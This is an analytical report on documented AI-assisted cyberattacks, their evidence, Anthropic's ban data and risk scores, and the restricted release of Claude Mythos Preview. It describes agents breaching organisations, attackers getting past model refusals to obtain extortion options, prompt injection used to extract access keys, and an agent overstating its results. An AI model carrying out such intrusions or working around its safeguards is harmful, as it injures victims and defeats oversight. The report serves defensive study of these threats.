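The reported totals are counts of records, not victims. Live Science quotes Sela on "195 million identities", but Mexico has only about 130 million people. A tax register can include companies, dead people and duplicates, and a civil registry has entries for births, marriages and deaths over many decades. The same quotation lists just "295 civil records" among entries that run into the millions, which is probably a mistake, since SOCRadar and Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* both give 220 million. Hackread says the attacker "accessed" the tax records, while SOCRadar says they were stolen. Someone with a live connection to a database can access its records without stealing all of them.

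Another widely repeated figure is 150 gigabytes of stolen data. The five largest sets of citizens' records in the table total about 436 million records, so 150 gigabytes would allow about 340 bytes per record, or two or three sentences of text. That is a reasonable size for a database row but far too small for a scanned document. The two figures could therefore describe the same theft, though nobody has shown that they do.

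The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, mentions a denial by the authorities. A complete denial is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes the firm's own analysis of files from the attacker's server, which included logs that began on 27 December, Spanish-language conversations with Claude, internal passwords and personal records. The same server appears in a timeline by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These findings don't confirm every number in Gambit's list, which only the agencies could do.

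The security firm CovertSwarm raised narrower doubts about Gambit's first account in *Claude AI jailbreak Mexico government data breach*. It suggested that the account's claims about passwords might be "imprecise marketing language" and asked whether anyone had tested the attack plans that Claude produced. The April report answers the second question at least partly, because it counts commands that the agent ran on live systems.

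### What the bans achieved

*Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. An Anthropic representative said the company used examples of malicious activity to improve Claude and that its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt misuse. OpenAI also said it had identified and banned accounts, according to Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach* (2026).

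Unit 42 links the operation in Gambit's report to a later intrusion at a transport organisation, in April 2026, and to servers that were still in use in June. The later targets included Mexican ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. In April the attackers repeatedly failed to copy sensitive data and went through a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the one before. They had also set up their own chat interface, which could connect to several companies' models. An operator with such an interface can switch to another model after a ban, although Unit 42 doesn't report that this happened. Unit 42 groups attacks by their technical traces, so different people may have carried out the later ones.

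Unit 42 also tracked a separate campaign against Brazilian financial firms, whose operators worked in a similar way. Trend Micro found two campaigns in Latin America with very similar tactics, which it took as a sign that separate groups were adopting AI agents independently. Unit 42 drew much the same conclusion about its two campaigns, but found that they shared some of the infrastructure that relayed their traffic. The similarity could therefore come partly from a common supplier, or simply from the groups asking similar models for help.

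### A novice whose server gave him away

The second attacker was much less capable. In June 2026, OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described an intruder who had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory contained full installations of Claude Code and Codex, logs of more than 1,000 sessions, and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

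The logs included the attacker's instructions, the agents' actions, the models' reasoning before each answer, and every block by a safeguard. They were so large that the researchers had Claude build a program to help sort them. Claude's safeguards interrupted this defensive work several times. In the attacker's sessions, Claude's safeguards had blocked activity nine times and Codex's safeguards once, which is about one block per hundred sessions.

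According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often gave only vague directions, and Claude worked out the rest. It researched a company's internet-facing services, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, checked that they gave access and collected data. After a successful break-in, it drafted a report explaining how it had got in and estimating the data's value. In those cases Claude chose the steps as well as carrying them out, so the novice gave his agent more freedom than the experienced attacker in Mexico did. He may have had little choice, since a person can't order a step he doesn't know about.

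Most of the models' refusals came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data, often on the correct grounds that an honest security test would not involve this. He eventually obtained a list of options, including extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. The logs contain no confirmation that he made money from any of them, though he could have been paid through a channel that left no trace on the server. Profiting would have been difficult because, even with an agent that is good at running commands, a thief needs a buyer who trusts him or a victim who believes his threats.

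He also revealed his identity to the agents. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

The attacker's copy of Claude Code was also stolen, from a software developer who used it to design websites. Someone compromised the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied all of it to a machine the attacker controlled. The same directory held other stolen installations. This is a problem for safeguards that depend on knowing the customer, because an attacker who takes over a working installation may also benefit from its owner's good reputation. In this case, an identity check would have identified the web developer rather than the attacker.

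A researcher at OALABS Research who signs as Sergei argues that making the models refuse more would mostly hamper legitimate testers, who describe their work in the same terms as this attacker did. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation old by then, and Sergei thinks less restrictive models such as China's Kimi could probably do the same. He also doubts that people, let alone models, could tell an authorised test from a real attack.

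That is convincing for a single request but less so for an account's whole history. A tester normally works for a client and has no reason to ask how much the client's data would sell for. This user had broken into more than a dozen companies and then asked for a ranking by value. A developer that reviewed the account's earlier sessions after the question about money would have had much better evidence than any single command could provide. But a more careful thief would avoid triggering that review by asking a different model about money.

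### Skill, scale and response in the two cases

| | Mexican breach | OALABS case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | Experienced, with gaps | Novice |
| Known victims | At least 9 government organisations | At least 14 companies |
| Agent sessions | 34 on victims' systems | More than 1,000 |
| Direction | About one prompt for every five commands | Often vague |
| Safeguards | Repeated refusals, some approaches abandoned | Ten recorded blocks |
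| Developers' response | Investigation and bans | None reported |

The novice reached more organisations, but the attacker in Mexico gained much deeper access, controlling a state government's servers and forging documents from live data. Skill seems to have mattered less for getting in than for knowing what to do next. However, two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the Mexican agencies' old software must have helped the attacker. The novice used roughly 70 sessions for each known victim, compared with about four in Mexico. That is consistent with an unskilled person trying many things until something worked, but a session can last a minute or a day, and some of the Mexican break-ins were manual.

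In both cases the developers' servers processed the requests during the intrusions, but the public learned of the intrusions from outsiders. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* says researchers discovered the Mexican breach only after recovering material from the attacker's servers. Anthropic may have noticed some of the activity earlier, but the response Bloomberg reported was to Gambit's claims. Help Net Security's account of the OALABS case includes no response from either developer.

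### Two faster campaigns

Both attackers worked through their victims more or less one at a time. Two campaigns that came to light in the autumn moved much faster.

SOCRadar found the working directory of a group it calls CyberXero open to the internet, containing AI session logs and stolen data. According to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026), SOCRadar describes the group as a Russian-speaking, financially motivated broker that breaks into systems and sells the access, and that had been active since at least July. SOCRadar confirmed that the group stole data from four Ukrainian organisations, including more than 628,000 records about Ukrainian individuals, and also broke into systems in Poland, China and the Netherlands.

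CyberXero ran two operations at once. One was an automated campaign against websites and online shops around the world. In a single run, it scanned 4,708 targets, gained administrator access to 429 of them (9 percent), and then installed 32 backdoors in 61 seconds. The other was a manual campaign against Ukrainian energy and infrastructure companies, including a heating provider in Kharkiv. Claude Code ran on the attacker's main workstation with 51 specialised agents for jobs such as scanning and reconnaissance.

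An ordinary script could also plant a back door every two seconds, so the speed is less telling than CyberXero's decision to keep the manual approach for its most carefully chosen targets. A broker can tolerate losing nine out of ten random websites, but a mistake at a power company may close its only way in.

In September, Google's team for tracking attackers, Google Threat Intelligence Group, described a financially motivated group that used an autonomous multi-agent system to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. John Hultquist, the Google team's chief analyst, told The Hacker News (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026) that criminals would gravitate to attacks "faster than we can respond to". Anthropic's staff took ten days to trace the extent of the Chinese campaign after noticing it. An investigation at that pace could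 warn the victims of a six-hour theft but not interrupt it. The number of intrusions may be smaller than the number of stolen credentials, because one organisation may lose hundreds and some credentials may no longer work.

By late November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) was reporting "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a cloud security firm that sells protection against such attacks. They had already linked nine incidents disclosed at AI developer platforms in October to the same trend.

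### What an attacker's logs can prove

An attacker's machine may hold evidence that no single AI developer can see. Gambit could see how Claude and GPT-4.1 were used together, and OALABS could see the same for Claude and Codex. Investigators can also find the stolen files, scripts that the attacker wrote without help, and signs of manual work. This evidence let Gambit put a figure on Claude's share of the remote commands, whereas Anthropic inferred its equivalent figure for the Chinese campaign.

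Other people can also check such evidence. Dragos examined part of Gambit's material, and Oasis Security worked from files on the attacker's server. If Gambit had exaggerated to attract customers, it would have risked being caught, a risk that a developer with exclusive access to the records does not run. Security firms have commercial reasons to make attacks sound alarming, but they have less reason than a developer to flatter or protect a particular model.

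Logs can still be wrong, because they record what an agent reported. The agent in the Chinese campaign, for example, reported credentials that did not work. Investigators need the stolen data or evidence from the victim before they can count a breach that an agent claims. McCarthy and Ramati were unusually well placed to check, because the operator's leaked logs let them follow one attack from both sides. An attacker may also have deleted or altered files before anyone copied them. Even a complete log does not measure uplift, which is how much more the attacker could do with the agent than without it.

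The larger problem is that the evidence overrepresents careless attackers. These investigators learned about people who left a server open or put their tools on someone else's machine. Unit 42 considers such mistakes the most reliable way to track less experienced attackers who adopt AI. Experienced attackers make them too, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the Talos collection includes hackers of all skill levels. But a group that cleans up after itself will rarely appear in a collection of abandoned logs. The developer discovered the Chinese group by watching its own servers.

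## What Anthropic's records of banned users show

An AI developer's records can include attackers who are too careful to leave their logs in the open, but only if the developer notices those attackers. Anthropic used such records for a statistical study of 832 banned accounts, published in June 2026, and a report on its most notable recent cases, published that September.

### How the study chose and classified accounts

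In the June study, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had identified them through automatic safeguards and its own investigations. The team chose these accounts from the larger number banned in that period because they had enough detail about the user's activity to compare it with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods.

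For each account, the team summarised the user's activity, extracted the methods described in the summary and matched each one to an entry in the catalogue. This gave 13,873 matches to 482 techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's broad aims. The median account had 16 techniques. The American telecoms company Verizon published an earlier version of the analysis in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). According to that report, the matches cover both users who had Claude write code for a technique and users who had it carry the technique out. So a person who asked for a password-stealing program and a person whose agent stole passwords could look the same in the data.

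This method favours accounts that left a lot of evidence. A coding agent's session contains commands and results as well as questions, so misuse of Claude Code may have been easier to classify than misuse in a few vague chats. The study also treats each account as one "actor", although attackers often have several accounts. The Chinese espionage group, for instance, spread its work over many. The 832 accounts may therefore belong to fewer than 832 attackers.

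### Most users were preparing attacks

| What the user sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

Of the 832 banned accounts, four in five misused Claude Code, but only 54, about one in fifteen, used AI to move through a network. Most of those who misused Claude Code seem to have used it to write malicious software. Copying data out, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and causing damage together made up only 8.7 percent of all matches.

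Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than once they are inside a network. That is true of the attackers' use of Claude, but they may have done the later work with ordinary tools or another company's model.

Over the year, use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. Use for building attack tools fell by 12 percent and for phishing (tricking people with false messages) by 8.6 percent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as a move from getting into systems to working inside them. The longer study calls the shift "subtle", and the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year.

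### The risk score

The researchers also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts. "Threat" (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the user meant harm, how skilled they seemed, and how hard they tried to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" (up to 35) covers how much the model could help with the harm and which interface the user chose. Claude Code and direct programmatic access get the most interface points because they can automate actions. "Impact" (up to 30) covers the actual or potential consequences.

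Traditional risk formulas multiply these three quantities, since an attack that lacks one of them should fail. The table below compares the two methods for three invented accounts. The multiplied score is 100 times the product of the three parts, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum.

| | Skilled malware author, no known victim | Clumsy thief, small theft | Clumsy thief, large theft |
|---|---|---|---|
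| Threat (out of 35) | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| Vulnerability (out of 35) | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| Impact (out of 30) | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Added | 56 | 40 | 56 |
| Multiplied | 0 | 6 | 15 |

Multiplying the scores gives the malware author a zero, even though that person has working malware and might use it tomorrow. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that such a case would still stand out. They also give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplication would again give a zero, because the user intends no harm, but a developer would want to know that its model had done this.

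Because the score is a sum, the malware author, who has not yet harmed anyone, ties with the thief who stole a great deal. The researchers accept this and say their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A rise in the scores is therefore not evidence that damage has risen by the same amount.

### Skill as a weak predictor

Guru and colleagues tested whether more skilled attackers are more dangerous by removing the skill grade from the score and comparing it with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8 percent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried had a similar correlation, 0.27. Anthropic adds that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most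 skilled about 20.

Moving through networks was the better marker. The 54 accounts that used AI for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

These results may understate how much skill matters. Claude itself graded the users' skill from their prompts and tool use, and an expert who gives an agent short orders may look much like a novice. Such errors would weaken any correlation. The study also included only people who had done enough to earn a ban and leave a detailed record. If unskilled people rarely get that far, skill may matter more among would-be attackers in general than it did in this group.

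The scoring method could partly explain the link between network movement and higher risk scores. Guru and colleagues write that they give these techniques the highest risk weight. If that means accounts get extra points for using them, those accounts will score higher. The researchers checked the skill grade for circularity and found that leaving it out barely changed the ranking, but they report no such check for network movement.

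Users of the chat window, the API and the coding agent had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, even though the score gives fewer points for using the chat window. Either the difference in points is small, or chat users offset it by behaving worse in other ways.

Still, the study makes a good case that a list of the techniques an account used is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The group behind the Chinese espionage campaign used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out for its scaffold, which had an AI system choose the steps of the attack. MITRE's catalogue had entries for the individual steps but none for this behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add it.

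### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

The share of accounts in the study at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

Almost all of the rise must have come from accounts moving from low to medium risk. Verizon, whose version of the study covered 793 of Anthropic's accounts over eleven months, reports that fewer than 1 percent of them, or at most seven, were at high or critical risk. If the two halves of the full study were about equal in size, roughly 370 accounts were at medium risk or above. Unless the twelfth month was very unusual, only a handful of those were above medium.

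The line between low and medium is also near the middle of the group's scores, since most accounts fell below it in the first half of the period and above it in the second. When many scores are close to a line, a small general increase can move many of them above it. That would explain how the share of accounts above the line grew by 23 percentage points while the techniques changed only a little.

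The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at noticing people who work inside networks, it would have banned more of them even if their number had not changed. The company also released stronger models during the year, and the score includes how much the model can help, so the same request could have scored higher in February 2026 than in March 2025. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the stronger model and would not be evidence that the users had changed.

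Anthropic was also scoring its own users, partly with its own model and classifiers. A rising score is embarrassing for the company because attackers used its product, but it also supports the company's warnings about AI and its case for stronger safeguards. Outsiders could test the grading by scoring a random sample of the account summaries without knowing which half of the year each came from. This would show whether the graders had become stricter, but not whether the detection systems had started catching different people.

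### The September cases

Anthropic's September report describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are not typical of misuse. The company labels each attacker with a GTG ("generative threat group") number, even when the attacker is one person.

| Actor | What the agents did with little supervision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took mail from at least eight |
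| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion collective | Collected credentials and extracted data in some of the thefts | Reached thousands of organisations through their software suppliers |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Searched for software flaws and gathered documents around the clock | Targeted about 50 organisations and got into at least three |
| GTG-50029, lone French-speaking hacktivist | Surveyed targets, reviewed code and checked findings | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
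| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking and financially motivated | Tested and exploited websites | Stole AI access keys but never reached the unreleased model it wanted |

The Russian group GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools, and alter the tools until the products no longer detected them. Normally, once defenders learn to recognise a piece of malware, its owners must spend time and money replacing it. Anthropic argues that using agents this way shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory". A person still chose each target. The group concentrated on Ukraine's government and armed forces and on companies that make military drones, and it stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

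Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links this group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. In July, Microsoft had described the group's method of attacking hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi suppliers, which supports part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for several of the September cases. Critics had wanted such indicators in the November report.

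The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted speed and volume. One of their intrusions went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker broke into a single supplier and took data from thousands of its customers. The number of victims is not due to AI alone, since anyone who breaks into a supplier can reach its customers. Agents helped most with understanding each unfamiliar system and writing tools to extract its data.

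GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Anthropic traced its operators to the Chinese city of Changsha and identified two of them as undergraduates, though neither was a novice. Both were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their agents searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month. Some of these may not be real, since the agent in the 2025 campaign often overstated its results, but the operators did confirm several flaws in one major product in their own laboratory.

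Anthropic calls this an espionage operation because the group surveyed foreign governments and collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Oddly, the operators limited their hands-on intrusions to victims inside China. That could fit a contractor practising on domestic targets or students with mixed motives, but the published evidence doesn't show which they were.

The lone hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The attacker then combined stolen material with older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and built a website where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement. Building a search service of that size would normally take a team of programmers, and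 the agent's ordinary skill at software engineering seems to have added more to the harm here than in the other cases.

GTG-50020 first targeted hotel-booking and financial companies. It stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one of them and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then turned to the AI industry, using prompt injection to make an AI supplier's automatic testing system reveal access keys for several companies' models. It used the stolen keys in further attacks. A follow-on campaign attacked roughly 30 AI companies in a similar way over about four days. The attacker's stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

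Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly makes an operation cheaper and faster, so targets that were once not worth the trouble become worth attacking. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from an attack.

The company also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, although GTG-10007 found unknown flaws and the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites. These statements are consistent if "technique" means a general method, because breaking in through a software flaw is an old method even when the flaw is new.

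### Why stolen keys weaken bans and identity checks

A business that builds a product on Claude gets an access key, a string of characters that its software sends with every request so that Anthropic knows which customer to charge. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer. Many businesses accidentally leave their keys in published code, phone apps or websites. Criminals constantly search for these keys and sell them through brokers.

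According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, the victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys automatically as soon as it obtained them. Another group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials when they signed up.

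A ban works by making an attacker start again. If Anthropic bans the account of a victim whose key was stolen, it cuts off an honest customer, and the thief switches to the next stolen key. An attacker who holds 20 stolen keys and loses one a week could carry on for more than four months. The attacker could also create 20 new accounts, but each would need payment details and start with no history.

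Identity checks have a similar weakness, as the web designer's stolen copy of Claude Code in the OALABS case showed. In another case, one of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, even an attacker who used their own name could have shown a record of legitimate security work.

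Stolen keys also make it harder to judge an account by its history. The hacktivist spread requests over several keys so that they blended in with the owners' normal traffic. A company's key may carry requests from thousands of its users, so a few strange requests are easy to miss.

Stolen keys weaken misuse classifiers less, since classifiers examine the content of a request, whoever sends it. Anthropic says the attackers in these cases stole the keys from its customers and did not compromise its own systems. Part of the defence therefore depends on thousands of other businesses, which Anthropic urges to protect their keys as carefully as their other important passwords.

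The June study might also miss attackers who use only stolen keys, because they may never have an account for Anthropic to ban and so would not be among the 832.

### Which models the attackers used

In all the cyber cases in the September report, attackers used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic writes that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos", its more capable families, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The report also covers other kinds of misuse, including propaganda and fraud, and the only exception it names is somebody's use of a Fable or Mythos-class model for illicit distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

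The finding covers only what Anthropic found in the cases in this report, which run to August 2026. It doesn't distinguish attackers who never tried these models from attackers the safeguards stopped. The June study doesn't cover Mythos, because its data end in March 2026 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April.

### Counts from outside Anthropic

Verizon's breach report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, but its figures on how attackers use AI come from Anthropic's 793 accounts, so they can't confirm Anthropic's findings. Verizon added its own analysis and a comparison with breaches that other organisations had recorded.

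Verizon first checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted the known hacking tools and malicious programs in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. The attackers were mostly asking for things that many existing programs could already do. This test would have missed a completely new method because Anthropic had matched everything to a catalogue of known methods.

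The comparison with real breaches is more informative. When attackers sought AI's help getting into a system, 44 percent of the techniques involved phishing and 32 percent involved exploiting vulnerabilities. If AI were making phishing against organisations much more successful, phishing's share of breaches should have grown. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), it stayed at 16 percent. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the number of phishing breaches could have grown without changing that share if other breaches grew just as fast. Verizon's data also end in October 2025, so they would miss most of any change in the second half of the year covered by Anthropic's records.

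Exploitation of vulnerabilities grew to 31 percent of breaches and became the most common way for attackers to get in. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) mistakenly attributes that 31 percent to AI-assisted attacks, but the figure covers all exploitation, with or without AI.

Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but added that this assessment might be out of date by the time anyone read it.

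News Times' *AI related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026) quotes a finding from the security firm CrowdStrike, not Anthropic, that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89 percent in 2025. This counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI did the work, so it might include those by a gang that uses a chatbot to correct its spelling. Unless CrowdStrike followed the same groups in both years, the increase could also come from existing gangs starting to use AI.

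The latest outside evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations deal with attacks. On 24 November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B and Ellen, 2026), a post about attacks that use ready-made AI hacking frameworks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. One of these AI hacking frameworks was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

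The NCSC gave no figure for the rise it reported, so nobody can compare it with Anthropic's or CrowdStrike's. It agrees with Anthropic and Verizon that the methods are old. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agency says the tools offer no new capability, but also that they bring "an uplift in capability". It seems to mean the tools do familiar things faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

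Only three weeks earlier, the agency's annual report had been worded less confidently. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements could both be true if attackers were making much more use of old weaknesses but not yet exploiting the newly discovered ones. Reports from September and October may also still have been arriving when the agency wrote its annual report.

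According to Martin, the NCSC blames the rise largely on easily obtained hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attack that ran on an open model would not appear in Anthropic's records, and one that went through a reseller might appear only as odd traffic on an honest customer's account. Anthropic's published cases also stop in August, just before the rise the NCSC describes.

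## The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

In November 2025 Anthropic defended releasing models that attackers had misused, arguing that defenders needed them too. Five months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. From 7 April 2026, only selected organisations could use it, and only for security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

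Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven main partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and committed to reporting its findings within 90 days.

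### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, presents the evidence. Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy. The company ran 35 hacking puzzles from a public set called Cybench, and the model solved every one in all ten tries. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from short descriptions, it scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

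A test on the Firefox browser showed a much larger difference. Anthropic gave the models 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn these into working exploits, with five tries per group. In earlier work Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did it very reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

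Outside testers also found limits to the model's abilities. It failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs).

### A discretionary choice

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because, in testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Defenders would value this ability, but it could also speed up attacks if anyone could use the model.

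A footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under that policy, the company assessed the danger from chemical and biological weapons, from models acting against their developers' wishes, and from automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It reported the hacking results in a separate section. So the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model because of hacking, the danger that worried it most, and would not have stopped the company from reversing its decision soon afterward.

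The law didn't require withholding the model either. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's commentary from April, points out that California makes large developers assess catastrophic risks but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. CMS concluded that the choice was broadly up to the companies.

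### The British test

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently in two ways. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time in one of them, a set of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

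The other test was closer to a real intrusion. The institute built a simulated company network, gave the model access to it and told it to attack. A full takeover took 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed it.

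An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, five attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert defenders. The practice network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

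A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version took over the same network in six of ten attempts. It also completed the institute's industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that simulation before.

### How a head start is supposed to work

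Project Glasswing is based on the expectation that other developers will eventually build equally capable models and that some of those models will reach attackers. If defenders use such a model first, they can fix the flaws that attackers would have found.

An attacker may need only one flaw, so fixing only some flaws can achieve little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 flaws and an attacker with a strong model has a 5 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker is 99 percent likely to find at least one. If defenders fix 60 flaws first, that chance falls only to 87 percent. They would have to fix 90 to bring it to 40 percent.

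Some real flaws are easier to find than others, which should help defenders. In the Firefox test, almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, even when the runs started from different crashes. If attackers' models behave the same way, defenders who fix whatever their model finds first will remove the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. But when Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview used other flaws and still did better than its predecessors.

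The head start works only if defenders fix flaws before rival developers catch up, the model stays out of attackers' hands in the meantime, and the partners are the organisations whose software matters most.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Large companies that repair their own software seem to have done well. In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, and the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic did not give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

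Anthropic itself scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, and reported what it found to the maintainers. In May, the security site Openwall (2026) recorded the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
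| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed about one flaw for every seven new reports, so the backlog nearly tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That no longer explains the delay for the early reports, whose 90 days have passed. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have no known patch more than five months later.

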